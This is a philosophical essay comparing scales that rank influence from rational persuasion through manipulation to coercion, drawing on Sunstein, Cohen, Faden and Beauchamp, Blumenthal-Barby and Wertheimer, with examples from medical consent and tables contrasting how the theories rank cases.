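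A defender of pressure scales could reply that pressure depends on how much worse off a person will be if he refuses, not on how much he wants to accept. A man who turns down the million dollars keeps his shoes and loses nothing, whereas a man who refuses the gang member gets hurt. This accounts for the alley case and probably the teenager case.

It does not account for another of Cohen's cases, in which a person may lose either someone's encouragement or her welfare payments. Losing the encouragement may hurt as much or more, but people are much more inclined to call a threat to the payments coercive and a threat to the encouragement manipulative. Both threats would leave her worse off, so the difference must lie in the kind of thing she would lose. Szmukler and Appelbaum's levels partly reflect this, since they separate a clinician's disappointment from other threats, however much the disappointment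 hurts.

Cohen adds that even a perfectly ordered scale of pressure would need a point where manipulation ends and coercion begins, and that philosophers have proposed at least two. One is where the pressure becomes irresistible, and the other is where responsibility for the act shifts to the influencer. These points may not coincide. Suppose a manager tells a bookkeeper to falsify the accounts or lose her job. She could resist, as many people in her position have, but we might still hold the manager mainly responsible for the false accounts.

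### Scales of deliberation

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein helped to popularise nudges, which steer people by changing how choices are presented without forbidding anything, and which critics have often called manipulative. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2015) calls an attempt to influence people's choices manipulative "to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage" their ability to reflect and deliberate.

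This scale measures how much thinking an influence allows or invites. At one end is a sign warning drivers about deer, which gives them a fact and lets them decide what to do. At the other is subliminal advertising, which uses messages too brief to notice and tries to bypass deliberation, whether or not it succeeds. Manipulation therefore lies towards the subliminal end of this scale, whereas medical ethics places it in the middle. Sunstein treats a vivid presentation of the advantages of a particular mortgage as a borderline case. He considers some manipulation fairly harmless, such as a fictional pitch for a Kodak slide projector in the television series *Mad Men*, which ties the machine to the pain of nostalgia and the memory of a childhood carousel.

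Sunstein's definition combines a matter of degree ("to the extent") with a threshold ("sufficiently"). He thinks the threshold depends on the decision, because we can't tell whether someone has manipulated a person without asking how much reflection the question calls for. A jingle may be an acceptable way to sell a chocolate bar but not a thirty-year mortgage, even if listeners think equally little in both cases. He says the word "sufficiently" leaves some ambiguity, "and properly so".

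Sunstein also offers a rough sign for borderline cases. People who have been manipulated can often justly complain that they had no fair chance to decide for themselves, and they feel betrayed when they find out. The sign works less well when they never find out. His 2025 book *Manipulation* describes an experiment by Facebook's data scientists. For a week in 2012, they altered what 689,003 users saw, showing some of them fewer posts with positive words and others fewer posts with negative words. Users who saw fewer negative posts wrote fewer negative posts themselves, and the same held for positive ones. The effects were very small, but the experiment alarmed many people because it suggested that the platform could shift its users' moods.

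This experiment wouldn't register on any scale of pressure, because nobody threatened the users, offered them anything or sulked. It better illustrates the use of a scale of deliberation, since the users could hardly reflect on a change they didn't know about. Still, it doesn't quite fit Sunstein's earlier test, which covers efforts to influence choices, because the experiment first changed how people felt.

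Sunstein defines coercion as the threat or use of force and notes that it usually depends on transparency. A robber who says "your money or your life" needs his victim to understand the situation and think clearly about it. A threat can therefore engage deliberation far better than a jingle does, so a scale of deliberation oddly places it much nearer to the deer sign than to subliminal advertising. Sunstein also rejects the idea that coerced people have no alternative but to comply, since they can pay the fine, go to jail or try to flee. Faden and Beauchamp, by contrast, do not count a threat as coercion if the person can withstand it.

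In the published version of his earlier paper, however, Sunstein writes that manipulation can take away people's agency, and he places it on "a continuum for which coercion is the endpoint". This fits the rest of his account only if he has two scales in mind, one for how much an influence engages reflection and another for how much agency it takes away. A subliminal message that only made someone buy a different brand of cola would be at the extreme of the reflection scale but presumably far from the extreme of the agency scale.

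Sunstein raises a problem with his definition that he credits to the philosopher Anne Barnhill. People form some judgments automatically, and there is nothing wrong with that. Hardly anyone deliberates about whether she finds a food or a person attractive. If a friend uses vivid pictures to put her off someone she likes, he may well be manipulating her, even though her feelings never called for much reflection. Sunstein concedes that cases like this suggest his definition does not cover every kind of manipulation.

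Another difficulty comes from people who influence others through excellent arguments. Cohen retells Moti Gorin's story about Jacques, who believes in God and is convinced that without God he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, collects the best arguments against the existence of God and presents them to him. Jacques reflects on the arguments, accepts them and kills himself. James engaged his cousin's capacity for reflection, and his plan depended on it. Gorin and Cohen both regard this as manipulation. Someone who disagreed could call it another kind of monstrous act, perhaps closer to murder, and keep Sunstein's test intact. But if James did manipulate Jacques, an influence can score perfectly on this axis and still be manipulative.

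The opposite problem, that people constantly influence one another without any appeal to reflection, is less serious. A candidate who wears a good suit to an interview hopes to make an impression that the suit gives no rational support for, and people don't mind. Sunstein can say that the interviewer still reflects sufficiently. According to Cohen, this answer works only because "sufficiently" refers to prevailing norms, not to a fixed standard of good reasoning. If he is right, the same influence could be manipulative in a society where people expect plain dealing and acceptable in one where everybody exaggerates.

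A threshold that depends on norms and on the decision at hand is hard to write into a regulation. A lender wants to know whether an advertisement is legal before printing it, and a rule that depends on how much reflection a mortgage calls for gives it little guidance. In *> 50 Shades*, a reply to Sunstein, the marketing scholars Alba and Zheng (2016) propose a continuum of manipulation and add complications to his account. They sympathise with his attempt to define the problem but say that they "labor to provide actionable policy recommendations" because of philosophical and definitional difficulties. Sunstein had already given a similar reason for the law's general reluctance to police manipulation, namely that it has so many shades.

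Sunstein thinks the case for legal action gets stronger as the manipulator's motives become more selfish and as his efforts to bypass deliberation become more successful. Motive and success are both distinct from the degree of manipulation. A helpful friend and a predatory lender might bypass someone's judgment equally, but the law would have more reason to stop the lender.

*Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity* (Sunstein, 2016), a response to commentaries on Sunstein's paper, distinguishes the questions of what manipulation is, what is wrong with it, and when it might be justified. The test of sufficient reflection answers only the first question, so an influence can fail the test and still be justified.

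According to Sunstein, what is wrong with manipulation depends on whether one looks at dignity or at welfare. The dignity objection, that manipulators treat people as puppets, applies even when things turn out well. The welfare objection rests on the rule of thumb that people usually know their own interests best, which can fail when the manipulator is well informed and means well. Sunstein's example is a smoker who desperately wants to quit. Manipulating her into quitting may do her a great deal of good, and the welfare objection then has little force, even if the manipulator completely bypassed her judgment.

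### A scale of resemblance

The scales so far are all meant to measure a single thing, but Cohen doubts that any single thing is enough. In *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor* (2025), he argues that rational persuasion and other kinds of influence are often inseparable. Someone who says "Go on, do as you said!" may be giving an order, pleading, or sneering because he knows the other person can't do it, and only his tone and manner show which. If all influence through tone and manner were manipulation, practically all speech would be manipulative. So Cohen does not think we can identify manipulation by looking for influences other than argument.

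Cohen thinks we recognise manipulation by perception. As features of an influence gradually change, at some point we begin to see the influencer as operating the other person like a machine. He calls this "mechanification" and regards it as a metaphor that is part of the meaning of the word "manipulation". This fits ordinary speech quite well, since people complain of someone who pushes their buttons or pulls their strings.

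Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation*, a chapter on the anatomy of the concept, lists ten criteria that contribute to this impression:

- the kind of intention the influencer has, such as an intention to work on someone as if on a mechanism
- how intense that intention is
- whether he gets into the other person's head
- whether he exploits a psychological vulnerability
- whether he bypasses or subverts the person's rational control
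- how far the influence is from being transparent
- its effect on the person
- whether he exercises it for his own sake
- whether he makes the person a pawn in some grand plan
- how little one would normally expect such influence in the situation

None of Cohen's ten criteria for manipulation is necessary. He treats manipulation as a cluster concept, whose instances resemble one another without all sharing one feature. The more criteria an influence meets, the closer it is to a prototypical case of manipulation, and many of the criteria are themselves matters of degree, so his scale has no clear boundary.

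An example from Cohen's opening chapter shows how this works. A shrewd beggar watches a family until they go into a shop that sells expensive chocolates, then asks the father for help. The father often gives to charity, but he would have walked past the beggar in the street. In the shop, his hand is already in his pocket, his children are watching, and it would be embarrassing to eat luxury chocolates in front of a poor man. He gives, acting on his own values and believing nothing false. But the beggar has studied him, worked out how he thinks, used his embarrassment and made him part of a plan that serves the beggar. This goes a long way towards the prototype of manipulation, although there is little pressure and little wrong with the father's reasoning.

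In the other example, a stranger asks a man called Smith whether the street leads to the market. Smith knows that it does, but he says "No clue!" to avoid a conversation. On Faden and Beauchamp's theory, a lie is a standard way of manipulating information. Cohen thinks that Smith does not manipulate the stranger at all, because he takes no interest in how the stranger's mind works and has no plan that involves him. Readers who think of every lie as manipulation will disagree, but Cohen's comparison with the beggar is a good one, because the honest man in these examples treats another person more like a machine than the liar does.

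Cohen's scale measures only how much something resembles manipulation, not how controlling or wrong it is. A blunt threat is also far from the prototype. Cohen says that someone can coerce almost mindlessly, whereas a manipulator has to know something about what moves the other person. Argument and armed robbery are therefore near the same end of his scale.

Cohen does not assign weights to the ten criteria. If one influence meets all the criteria that another meets, and more strongly, it is clearly more manipulative. But suppose one salesman is secretive and acts for his own profit, while another is quite open and exploits a widow's loneliness. Counting the criteria each one meets will not settle which is more manipulative, because the list does not specify how much secrecy matters compared with exploiting loneliness. Cohen relies on perception to determine which combinations qualify as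 manipulation. He accepts that people will disagree about particular examples, and this may be as much precision as the subject allows, given the variety of things people call manipulation. But two observers who see the same act differently have no further measurement to settle their disagreement.

In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen accepts that manipulation is often morally bad. But, building on his account of what manipulation is, he denies that it is bad at its core, or even typically bad. He thinks it seems so because the most extreme examples are bad and we take them as typical.

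He first argues that manipulation is not wrong in itself, even in the weak sense of always counting against an act in a way that other considerations could outweigh. It would always count against an act if every instance had some feature that makes acts wrong, but no such feature, whether deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. For example, a flatterer who praises only what he really admires deceives nobody.

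This argument is weaker than it looks, because each case of manipulation might have some wrong-making feature even if no single feature is present in all of them, just as all crimes might be wrong but for different reasons. Cohen needs cases of manipulation that have none of these features. In one of his examples, Michael gives Rachel excellent career advice that he means to follow himself. He knows that she compulsively does the opposite of whatever he does, so he hides his enthusiasm to stop her from rejecting good advice for a bad reason. Many people would find nothing wrong with this, but some would say that he should have trusted her with the truth. So the argument depends largely on how people judge cases like Michael's.

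The other step concerns whether manipulation is bad even when it isn't wrong. Cohen replies that manipulation is too important to a good human life for this to be plausible. He describes it as a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate, lowers their psychological barriers, and lets them understand one another where rational persuasion would be useless or would backfire. For example, a father whose small daughter refuses to get out of her pyjamas tells her that if she can dress faster than he can, she must be truly grown up. Explaining why children need clothes would make them both late.

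An obvious objection is that something can be indispensable and still bad, as wounds are in surgery. Cohen can reply that surgeons would gladly do without the wound, whereas it is far from clear that people would be better off without flirting, teasing or tact. In *Manipulation and Respect for Persons* (2025), he argues that play, politeness and the protection of privacy often involve manipulation that shows no disrespect, and that treating someone as if he were a machine need not amount to treating him as an object. In *On Manipulation in Politics* (2025), he extends the argument to government, claiming that some manipulation would remain even in a realistic utopia, for instance in mobilising citizens, negotiating and keeping a state stable. Manipulation is much riskier there than in a nursery, and politicians are not the best judges of whether their own manipulation merely keeps things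 running smoothly.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a morally neutral concept of manipulation leaves out the disapproval people usually express when they call an influence manipulative. Part of this dispute may be about which cases to count. Most manipulation is obviously harmless if the word covers every kind smile and tactful silence, but a good deal of it may be bad if the word covers only influences close to the prototype. Any claim about what manipulation is typically like therefore depends on how far down the scale it extends, and Cohen holds that there is no clear boundary.

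### Where the rankings disagree

We can compare the scales by applying them to five ways of getting a patient to take a drug he has doubts about. In the first, his doctor gives him truthful reasons for taking it. In the second, she makes clear that she will be upset if he refuses. In the third, the hospital ticks the drug in advance on a form and he does not notice. In the fourth, a rich man who enjoys toying with people offers him a million dollars to take it. In the fifth, the doctor threatens to end all his care unless he takes it.

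None of these writers ranks exactly these five influences, so several entries in the table below are inferred from their definitions. The Nuffield Council designed its ladder for public policy, but the table applies it to a single patient. Griffiths and West would change at least the entry for truthful reasons, because they would count such reasons as a gain in autonomy.

The scales are fairly consistent about the truthful reasons, which never rank as manipulation. They differ most on the million dollars. For Feinberg it is presumably an enticement and exerts less force than an argument, but on a literal reading of Kligman and Culver it is coercive. The ticked box has no place on Szmukler and Appelbaum's scale because it puts no pressure on the patient, but by Sunstein's test it is probably the most manipulative of the five cases.

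| Scale and what it measures | Truthful reasons | Doctor's displeasure | Unnoticed ticked box | Million-dollar offer | Threat to end care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faden and Beauchamp: control | Persuasion, no control | Manipulation; controlling if he can't resist reasonably easily | Manipulation; controlling if he can't resist reasonably easily | Manipulation, never coercion | Coercion if irresistible, otherwise manipulation |
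| Feinberg: force | Persuasion | Manipulation | Manipulation, if it has a place | Enticement, below persuasion | Coercion or coercive pressure |
| Kligman and Culver: intention, then strength of incentive | Good-faith persuasion | Manipulation if calculated | Manipulation if calculated | Coercion, on a literal reading | Coercion if too strong for any rational person to resist |
| Szmukler and Appelbaum: treatment pressure | Persuasion (lowest of five levels) | Interpersonal leverage (second) | No place | Inducement (third) | Threat (fourth) |
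| Nuffield ladder: intrusion on choice | Information (second-lowest of eight rungs) | No place | Changed default (fourth) | Incentive (fifth) | Disincentive (sixth) |
| Sunstein: lack of sufficient reflection | Not manipulative | Partly manipulative | Probably the most manipulative of the five | Slightly manipulative, if at all | Coercive but not very manipulative |
| Cohen: resemblance to clear cases of manipulation | Very little | Considerable | Some | Considerable, because the rich man is toying with him | Little |

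## Can one scale capture how influence undermines choice?

A patient who overlooks a box that the hospital has ticked for him feels no pressure, but few people would say that the hospital gave him reasons. Several philosophers doubt that a scale running from persuasion to coercion can place this influence. Some would add a second scale, while others would stop ranking influences by control and ask different questions about them.

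### Trickery without pressure

Joseph Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that manipulation, unlike coercion, "does not interfere with a person's options" but corrupts the way the person decides or forms preferences. A robber makes one of his victim's options terrible but leaves the victim's reasoning alone. Because a con man spoils the reasoning and leaves the options as they are, a scale of pressure puts him at zero, level with a doctor who argues honestly.

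Raz's contrast doesn't fit every case of manipulation. Noggle mentions legislators who oppose a bill and attach a "wrecking amendment" so unappealing that the bill's own supporters vote it down. The supporters may understand exactly what has happened, and voting no may be their most sensible choice, yet their opponents have manipulated them by changing their options. Noggle also mentions gerrymandering, in which a party redraws electoral districts so that it wins without changing anyone's vote. A scale of control over choices can reasonably leave gerrymandering out because it doesn't influence anyone's choice. But neither example helps a scale of pressure rank the con man.

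Patricia Greenspan (2003), in *The Problem with Manipulation*, describes an act that combines pressure and trickery, in which a psychology class conditioned its behaviourist professor to move out of his preferred corner of the room. He could still lecture from the corner, but only by giving up his students' approving looks, so he faced something like a mild threat. He also didn't know that the students were doing it on purpose, and their looks would have mattered much less to him if he had. Greenspan writes that such cases "have a foot in both" coercion and deception, and that partly for this reason they do not fit squarely into either.

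The encyclopedia objects that some manipulation uses only pressure or only deception. Teenagers can press a friend to smoke without telling her anything false, and a swindler can misdirect someone without pressing him. One of Greenspan's own examples supports this. In some faculty meetings, everyone has to announce a vote before the secret ballot, which makes it harder to dissent although nobody hides anything.

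Faden and Beauchamp can accept this because they rank influences by how much control the influencer gains, not by pressure. Pressure and trickery are two ways of gaining that control. A man behind a locked door and a man who wrongly believes his door is locked will both stay in the room. Similarly, actuaries can compare smoking with motorcycling by the number of deaths each causes, although they kill in different ways.

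This is the best reply to Raz, since causes of different kinds can have effects of the same kind. But actuaries can count deaths, and it is not obvious what to count here. One candidate is how much an influence raises the chance that the person does what the influencer wants. By that measure, a truthful warning that a patient will go blind without an operation would usually be more controlling than a clumsy lie. To avoid that result, we would have to exclude any increase that comes from the patient weighing good reasons. We would then need to know which influences work through good reasons, which is what philosophers dispute when they disagree about manipulation.

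Noggle has since proposed another common measure in his "Mistake Account", published in 2025 and summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On this account, trickery leads someone to adopt a faulty belief or emotion, and manipulative pressure leads her to act against her own better judgment. For example, a mother who can't stand any more nagging buys her son a phone that she thinks he shouldn't have. Both are mistakes, so one could in principle rank manipulations by the size of the mistake. It is doubtful, though, that pressure always works this way. The patient who takes a drug to stay on good terms with his doctor may have sensibly judged that her goodwill is worth taking a daily tablet.

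### Influences that nobody notices, and influences that fail

Blumenthal-Barby points out that the 1986 test of resistibility misses concealed options and subconscious cues, because the person doesn't know there is anything to resist. The theory's other test, of the person's understanding, catches concealed options, but she thinks it disqualifies too many choices.

To show this, she borrows James Stacey Taylor's example of the English explorer Martin Frobisher, who made voyages to collect gold but brought home fool's gold. He was mistaken about what he was collecting, but he was still running his own life.

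The example shows that an ignorant man can govern himself, but not that an ignorant patient can consent. Consent permits someone to do a particular thing, and a patient who misunderstands an operation badly enough has agreed to something else. Blumenthal-Barby makes another, more troublesome comparison between two patients who know equally little about the risks of an operation. One knows little because the operation is new and nobody has the information yet. The other knows little because her doctor withheld the information to get her to agree. The test of understanding gives the same result for both, but Blumenthal-Barby thinks that the second doctor threatens his patient's autonomy in a way that mere lack of information does not. He has imposed his will on hers, and she would presumably object if she knew. A defender of the 1986 theory can say that only the second doctor manipulated information.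 That is true, but then the difference lies in what the doctor did, not in how much the patient understood.

Some influences get past both tests. In one of Blumenthal-Barby's examples, a government pumps the smell of delicious fruit through the vents of public transport so that people will eat better. A passenger who buys an apple as a result knows all she needs to know about apples, and she noticed nothing she might have resisted. Perhaps the smell reduced her control very little, because she could easily have walked past the fruit stall. That answer is good enough for an apple, but it would be less reassuring if a hospital found a scent that made patients more willing to sign consent forms.

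A scale that measured how hidden an influence is would rank the scent near the top, but it would miss other kinds of influence. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this definition leaves out nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, which are usually obvious.

Greenspan raises a problem about influences that people notice and resist. To get you to agree quickly, a colleague might look agitated and bring up serious administrative matters just as you are about to teach. Eventually you catch on and start to treat his agitation as a reason to wait. Greenspan thinks he has still violated your autonomy by introducing a distracting influence into your deliberations, even if you had enough self-control to dismiss it. On Faden and Beauchamp's account, he has not manipulated you, since they count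 an influence as manipulation only if it succeeds.

Defenders of the scale have a good answer here. Whether someone's choice was her own is a separate question from whether other people treated her properly while she was making it. You can refuse your colleague's request freely and still reasonably be annoyed with him. But this answer means that nobody can tell from the scale how badly someone has behaved.

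### Breaking up the middle category

Because Blumenthal-Barby finds the 1986 category of manipulation too broad to judge as a whole, she would drop the word and sort influences into five kinds:

- reason and argument
- nonargumentative influence that bypasses reason, such as framing, defaults and subconscious cues
- nonargumentative influence that counters reason, such as social pressure or playing on someone's desires
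- omission of information or options
- force or severe threats

People are often aware of influences that counter their reason, but not of those that bypass it. The same technique can therefore belong to different kinds in different circumstances. If someone hears that 86 per cent of the population wear seat belts and puts hers on without thinking about why, the statistic has bypassed her reason. If her boss announces a day for everyone to wear an "I got my flu shot" sticker to work, she knows she is under pressure, and the influence counters her reason. The kinds also overlap. Money for joining a weight-loss programme both gives a person something to weigh and excites her desires. Blumenthal-Barby accepts that her list is neither complete nor neatly divided.

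Unlike Faden and Beauchamp's three categories, these five don't form a scale. Omission comes fourth, next to force, but it need not be more controlling than social pressure. A doctor who forgets to mention a rare side effect controls her patient much less than one who shames him. Blumenthal-Barby doesn't think we can judge an influence by its kind, and she would instead ask three questions about autonomy. Does the influence significantly block or burden the person's options? Does the person know that someone is influencing her on purpose, and how? What is her attitude to being influenced in this way in this context, or what would it be if she knew?

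Blumenthal-Barby would then ask about the relationship between the two people. It matters what the person being influenced could reasonably expect from the influencer, what the influencer owes that person, and whether the influence would damage the relationship by implying that the person is not an equal or not capable. Few people mind when a shopkeeper arranges his display to draw attention to the expensive goods, or when a wife buys a new lawnmower because she knows that her husband loves tools and will want to use it. They are more likely to object when a doctor who knows that relative risks impress people more than absolute ones tells a woman how her risk of breast cancer compares with most women's so that she will take a preventive drug. Blumenthal-Barby thinks people react differently because we expect such tactics from shops and spouses but not from doctors, who ought to promote our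 ability to decide for ourselves.

In her best example, two doctors show the same patient the same vivid video of what might happen if he doesn't have surgery. One humbly thinks a video will help him appreciate the consequences better than a talk would. The other thinks the patient is an idiot who could not follow the reasons, and wants to frighten him. The patient senses each doctor's attitude, and only the second doctor's damages the relationship. If the video is equally hard to resist in both cases, the doctors gain the same amount of control, and the scale cannot distinguish them.

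Faden and Beauchamp could reply that the scale doesn't need to distinguish the two cases, since the patient's consent may be equally valid in both, even though the second doctor was contemptuous. Blumenthal-Barby's questions also still involve matters of degree, because someone has to decide when a burden on a person's options is "significant". She recognises that her question about attitudes can have two answers. Suppose a surgeon gives the survival rate and not the mortality rate. A patient might reject this if someone describes it as a way to make her more likely to consent, but accept it if someone describes it as a way to avoid frightening her. Blumenthal-Barby suggests asking whether the patient is satisfied with the process overall. So her questions are no more precise than the scale, but they cover important things that it leaves out.

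### Whether control can be measured without moral judgment

Faden and Beauchamp ask how controlling an influence is before they ask whether it is justified. If Alan Wertheimer is right, that order can't work for consent. He argues that no value-neutral account of voluntariness explains when and why consent is invalid, so we must first decide what people may do to one another.

Suppose a surgeon will remove a patient's ruptured appendix only if he agrees to pay her usual fee. He will die without the operation, and no other surgeon is nearby. The surgeon deliberately makes saving his life conditional on payment, and he can hardly refuse, but most people would say that his consent is valid. Now suppose a gunman will let him live only if he signs over the same amount of money. Most people would say that this consent is invalid, yet he is no freer to refuse the surgeon than the gunman. The difference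 in validity must therefore depend on something other than how hard it is to refuse.

Faden and Beauchamp would say that the gunman makes a threat and the surgeon an offer. But we need a baseline to tell threats from offers. In a passage that Bloche quotes, Wertheimer explains that a person makes a threat if he proposes to make someone worse off than the baseline, and an offer if he proposes to make them better off. The patient's baseline could be what will happen to him if the surgeon walks away, or what she owes him. On the second baseline, a surgeon who has promised to operate for free makes a threat when she demands money at the bedside.

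Wertheimer therefore builds morality into his test of coercion. As Bloche summarises it, a person is coerced only if the influencer proposed to make her worse off than a moral baseline and she was morally entitled to give in. Saying that she had "no choice" then means that nobody should hold her responsible for what she did. Wertheimer would apply the test by considering justice and rights, not social utility, but he says little about what justice requires.

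In Bloche's example of an HIV clinic, an uninsured woman who has recently married and wants children is ill with an infection that HIV has allowed to develop. The only clinic within a day's drive that provides free care to people like her will treat her if she promises not to become pregnant and accepts Norplant, a contraceptive implant. She agonises, tells her husband that she wishes she had never received this offer, and accepts. If the clinic owes her treatment, it is threatening to withhold something that is hers by right, but if it owes her nothing, it is offering to help her on a harsh condition. We could know exactly how hard it was for her to refuse without knowing whether the clinic had threatened her or made her an offer.

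Faden and Beauchamp can conclude that the clinic's proposal controlled her without calling it a threat, because they hold that an unwelcome offer can also control a person who can't reasonably easily resist it. They think a welcome offer, one that the person wants to receive, never does. Their example is an impoverished mother of five whom researchers offer twenty-five dollars a day for six days of painful and invasive procedures. She is horrified and desperately wishes nobody had asked her, but she says yes. Bloche objects that by accepting she shows that on balance she prefers the offer to doing without it, and that observers who still call it unwelcome are siding with the doubts she overrode, perhaps because they think the researchers are exploiting her.

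Bloche seems to be wrong that an offer can't be unwelcome to someone who accepts it. Before the researchers came, the mother was poor, but she had not turned down money for her children. Now she can stay out of the study only by turning it down. She can sensibly regret the offer and still think she had better accept it now that she has it. In a footnote, Bloche considers a similar case, an offer that causes distress that outweighs the benefit of accepting it, and replies that we would then need moral judgments to evaluate the distress. That may be so, but whether the mother wishes nobody had asked her is a fact about her.

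The best answer to Wertheimer is that measuring control can be useful even if it doesn't settle whether consent is valid. His second question, whether the person was entitled to give in, is hard to answer without knowing how difficult it would have been to resist. Few people, for example, would think a man was entitled to betray a friend because someone frowned at him.

This answer only partly helps Faden and Beauchamp, because they claim to explain autonomous authorisation by the absence of control. If the fee case is sound, they need at least one moral judgment, about what the surgeon owes her patient, before they can classify her demand. But the moralised accounts have a problem too. If we have to know whether an influence was legitimate before we can say whether consent was voluntary, we can't use the lack of voluntary consent to show that the influence was illegitimate. *When do nudges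 undermine voluntary consent?* takes a moralised view of medical nudges, on which a nudge undermines a patient's voluntary consent if and only if it cannot be justified to that patient.

Greenspan also thinks the wrong in manipulation is a kind of unfairness. She compares it to price-fixing, because the manipulator takes more than a fair share of power over the terms on which two people deal. This explains why people may forgive a subordinate who gets an idea accepted by letting the boss think it was his own. The terms were already unfair, and the manipulation partly makes up for that. But it would be odd to conclude that the boss had more control over his decision.

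### Control without a controller

The 1986 theory counts only purposeful influences as controlling, so a patient's cancer does not count. Bloche objects that people with aims other than reforming doctors could reasonably define control differently. Someone who wanted to relieve the poverty that drives people to accept bad treatment would have as good a reason to say that poverty controls those people. The physician Franz Ingelfinger, whom Bloche cites, wrote in 1972 that patients' incapacity and fears lend "some element of coercion" to the consent of every human subject in medical research.

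Sarah Buss and Harry Frankfurt also deny that purpose makes the difference, but they draw the opposite conclusion. As Blumenthal-Barby explains, they point out that everyone's desires result from a past and a world that nobody chose. We still regard people as governing themselves, so we should regard them that way even when another person deliberately shaped their desires. If purpose makes no difference, we can say either that circumstances control people or that manipulators don't. Faden and Beauchamp need to show that purpose does make a difference.

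Blumenthal-Barby suggests that deliberate influence might undermine choice more than chance does because people are more likely to reject a desire when they learn that someone gave it to them on purpose. They probably are, but this makes the difference depend on how people would react to learning where a desire came from. Another explanation is that consent regulates what people may do to one another. A patient's consent gives her surgeon permission to operate, and it would be strange if the surgeon, or anyone else, could obtain that permission by frightening her. Fear of the cancer itself is different, because no one created it to get her permission. This supports treating deliberate pressure as a special threat to valid consent, but not the stronger claim that nothing else can make a person's choice less her own.

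Two kinds of case make the stronger claim hard to believe. In the first, people influence others without meaning to. Greenspan describes a man who approves of women only when they take supportive roles. He is unaware that he does this and would resist being made aware of it. The women around him may gradually give up other ambitions. Because he isn't trying to influence them, Faden and Beauchamp's theory doesn't count this as control. But they single out intentional acts because people are responsible for them and could stop doing them. A man who refuses to notice his own behaviour is arguably responsible for it and could stop, so they have reason to include him.

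The other involves beliefs that nobody planted. Some researchers give heroin to people addicted to it, to study it as a treatment. *Providing free heroin to addicts participating in research* considers whether the participants' consent is voluntary, even assuming they can resist their desire for the drug. Their social circumstances may have convinced them that abstinence is impossible for people like them. This belief, though possibly false, can weaken their will to abstain even when nobody is controlling them and they could resist the drug.

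Faden and Beauchamp can handle this case and keep their requirement. If the participants wrongly believe that they couldn't stop taking heroin, they misunderstand one of their options, and a lack of understanding can defeat autonomy even if no one caused it. A researcher who knew this could try to correct the belief before asking for consent. This reply doesn't work for people who fully understand their bad circumstances. To cover them, the theory needs the looser rule that Beauchamp later adopted with Nelson and colleagues.

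### A space instead of a line

If pressure and deception are so different, perhaps each should have its own scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one scale that runs from rational persuasion to coercion according to the amount of pressure, and another that runs from rational persuasion to outright lying. Manipulation occupies the space between them, with rational persuasion, lying and coercion at its corners. Sulking would be near the side joining persuasion to coercion, and a misleading half-truth near the side joining persuasion to lying. The behaviourist professor's students would be somewhere in the interior.

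The political theorist Sapir Handelman suggested a strategy like this in 2009 and added a third dimension for how much control an influence exerts. The addition makes sense because pressure and deception describe the means of influence, while control describes the result. A threat that the victim dismisses would score high on pressure but low on control. On this reading, Handelman keeps Faden and Beauchamp's scale of control and adds two others that show how the influencer got the result.

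Cohen likewise locates manipulation by its relation to rational persuasion, deception and coercion. But some influences are still hard to place. The smell of fruit on the train, for example, is not an argument, a lie or a threat.

Placing influences in a space with dimensions such as pressure and deception doesn't by itself determine which of two is worse. In an invented example, three doctors each want a patient to agree to an operation, and an observer scores each doctor from 0 to 10 for pressure and for deception. Doctor A says that she may stop treating the patient if he refuses, and slightly exaggerates the benefits. Doctor B is friendly and relaxed but hides that a tablet would work as well. Doctor C sulks and leaves out some of the risks.

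| Invented case | Pressure | Deception | Equal weights | Double weight on pressure | Higher score only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 6 | 1 | 7 | 13 | 6 |
| Doctor B | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Doctor C | 4 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

The doctors' ranking depends on how we combine the observer's scores, even though her judgments of what they did stay the same. If we add the scores, B and C tie ahead of A. If pressure counts double, the order is A, C, B. If only each doctor's higher score counts, the order is B, A, C.

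With weighted sums, the order depends on the weight of pressure relative to deception. C ranks above B if pressure counts for more than deception. A ranks above B if pressure counts for more than 7/6 times as much as deception, and above C if it counts for more than 3/2 times as much. No positive weights can put C last, because that would require pressure to count both for less than deception and for more than 3/2 times as much. Someone who thinks C is the least controlling of the three must therefore reject weighted sums.

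One reason to reject them is that, under Faden and Beauchamp's two tests, a patient's good understanding can't make up for a lack of freedom, or the reverse. Suppose consent becomes invalid when either score reaches 5. Then A and B obtain invalid consent and C obtains valid consent, although C's total is as high as B's. The higher-score rule reflects this thinking, but it ignores the possibility that moderate pressure and moderate deception reinforce each other. A patient who is anxious about his doctor's mood may be less likely to ask what she has left out. In the behaviourist professor's case, the pressure worked only because he didn't know that the students were applying it on purpose, so we couldn't score his ignorance separately and add it to the pressure.

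Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. Suppose Doctor D scores 7 for pressure and 4 for deception. She ranks above A and C under every positive weighting, because she scores higher than A on both counts, and higher than C on pressure and the same on deception. But the order of D and B still depends on the weights, because B scores higher on deception. In general, one case ranks above another under every positive weighting only if it scores at least as high on both counts and higher on at least one. Otherwise, putting enough weight on the count where it scores lower reverses the order. No pair among A, B and C meets this condition.

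Someone who wants a complete ranking therefore has to justify the weights, and can't do so by appealing to common opinion about whether threats are worse than lies. James Edwin Mahon argues, against what he takes to be the usual assumption, that deception is morally worse than coercion, all else equal. But his claim concerns wrongness rather than control, and a lie might be morally worse than a threat that gains the same amount of control.

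### What people feel

Another way to test a ranking is to ask people who have been under pressure how coerced they felt. In the 1990s Charles Lidz and colleagues did this with recently admitted psychiatric patients, as part of a research programme on coercion supported by the MacArthur Foundation. Patients who reported threats or force tended to feel coerced, while persuasion and inducements made much less difference. This agrees with the usual order at its two ends, but doesn't show that people feel small differences between the influences in the middle.

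Patients also felt less coerced when they thought that other people had listened to them, acted out of concern and treated them fairly, which none of the pressure scales measures. Legal status was an imperfect guide to how coerced patients felt, since some who had formally admitted themselves felt coerced and some who had been legally committed did not. Perhaps fair treatment gives people more control, since someone who listens may change the plan. Or perhaps people who say that they felt coerced are partly complaining that others wronged them, as we would expect from Wertheimer's account. These explanations are hard to separate using the interviews, because the same patients reported both how others had treated them and how coerced they felt.

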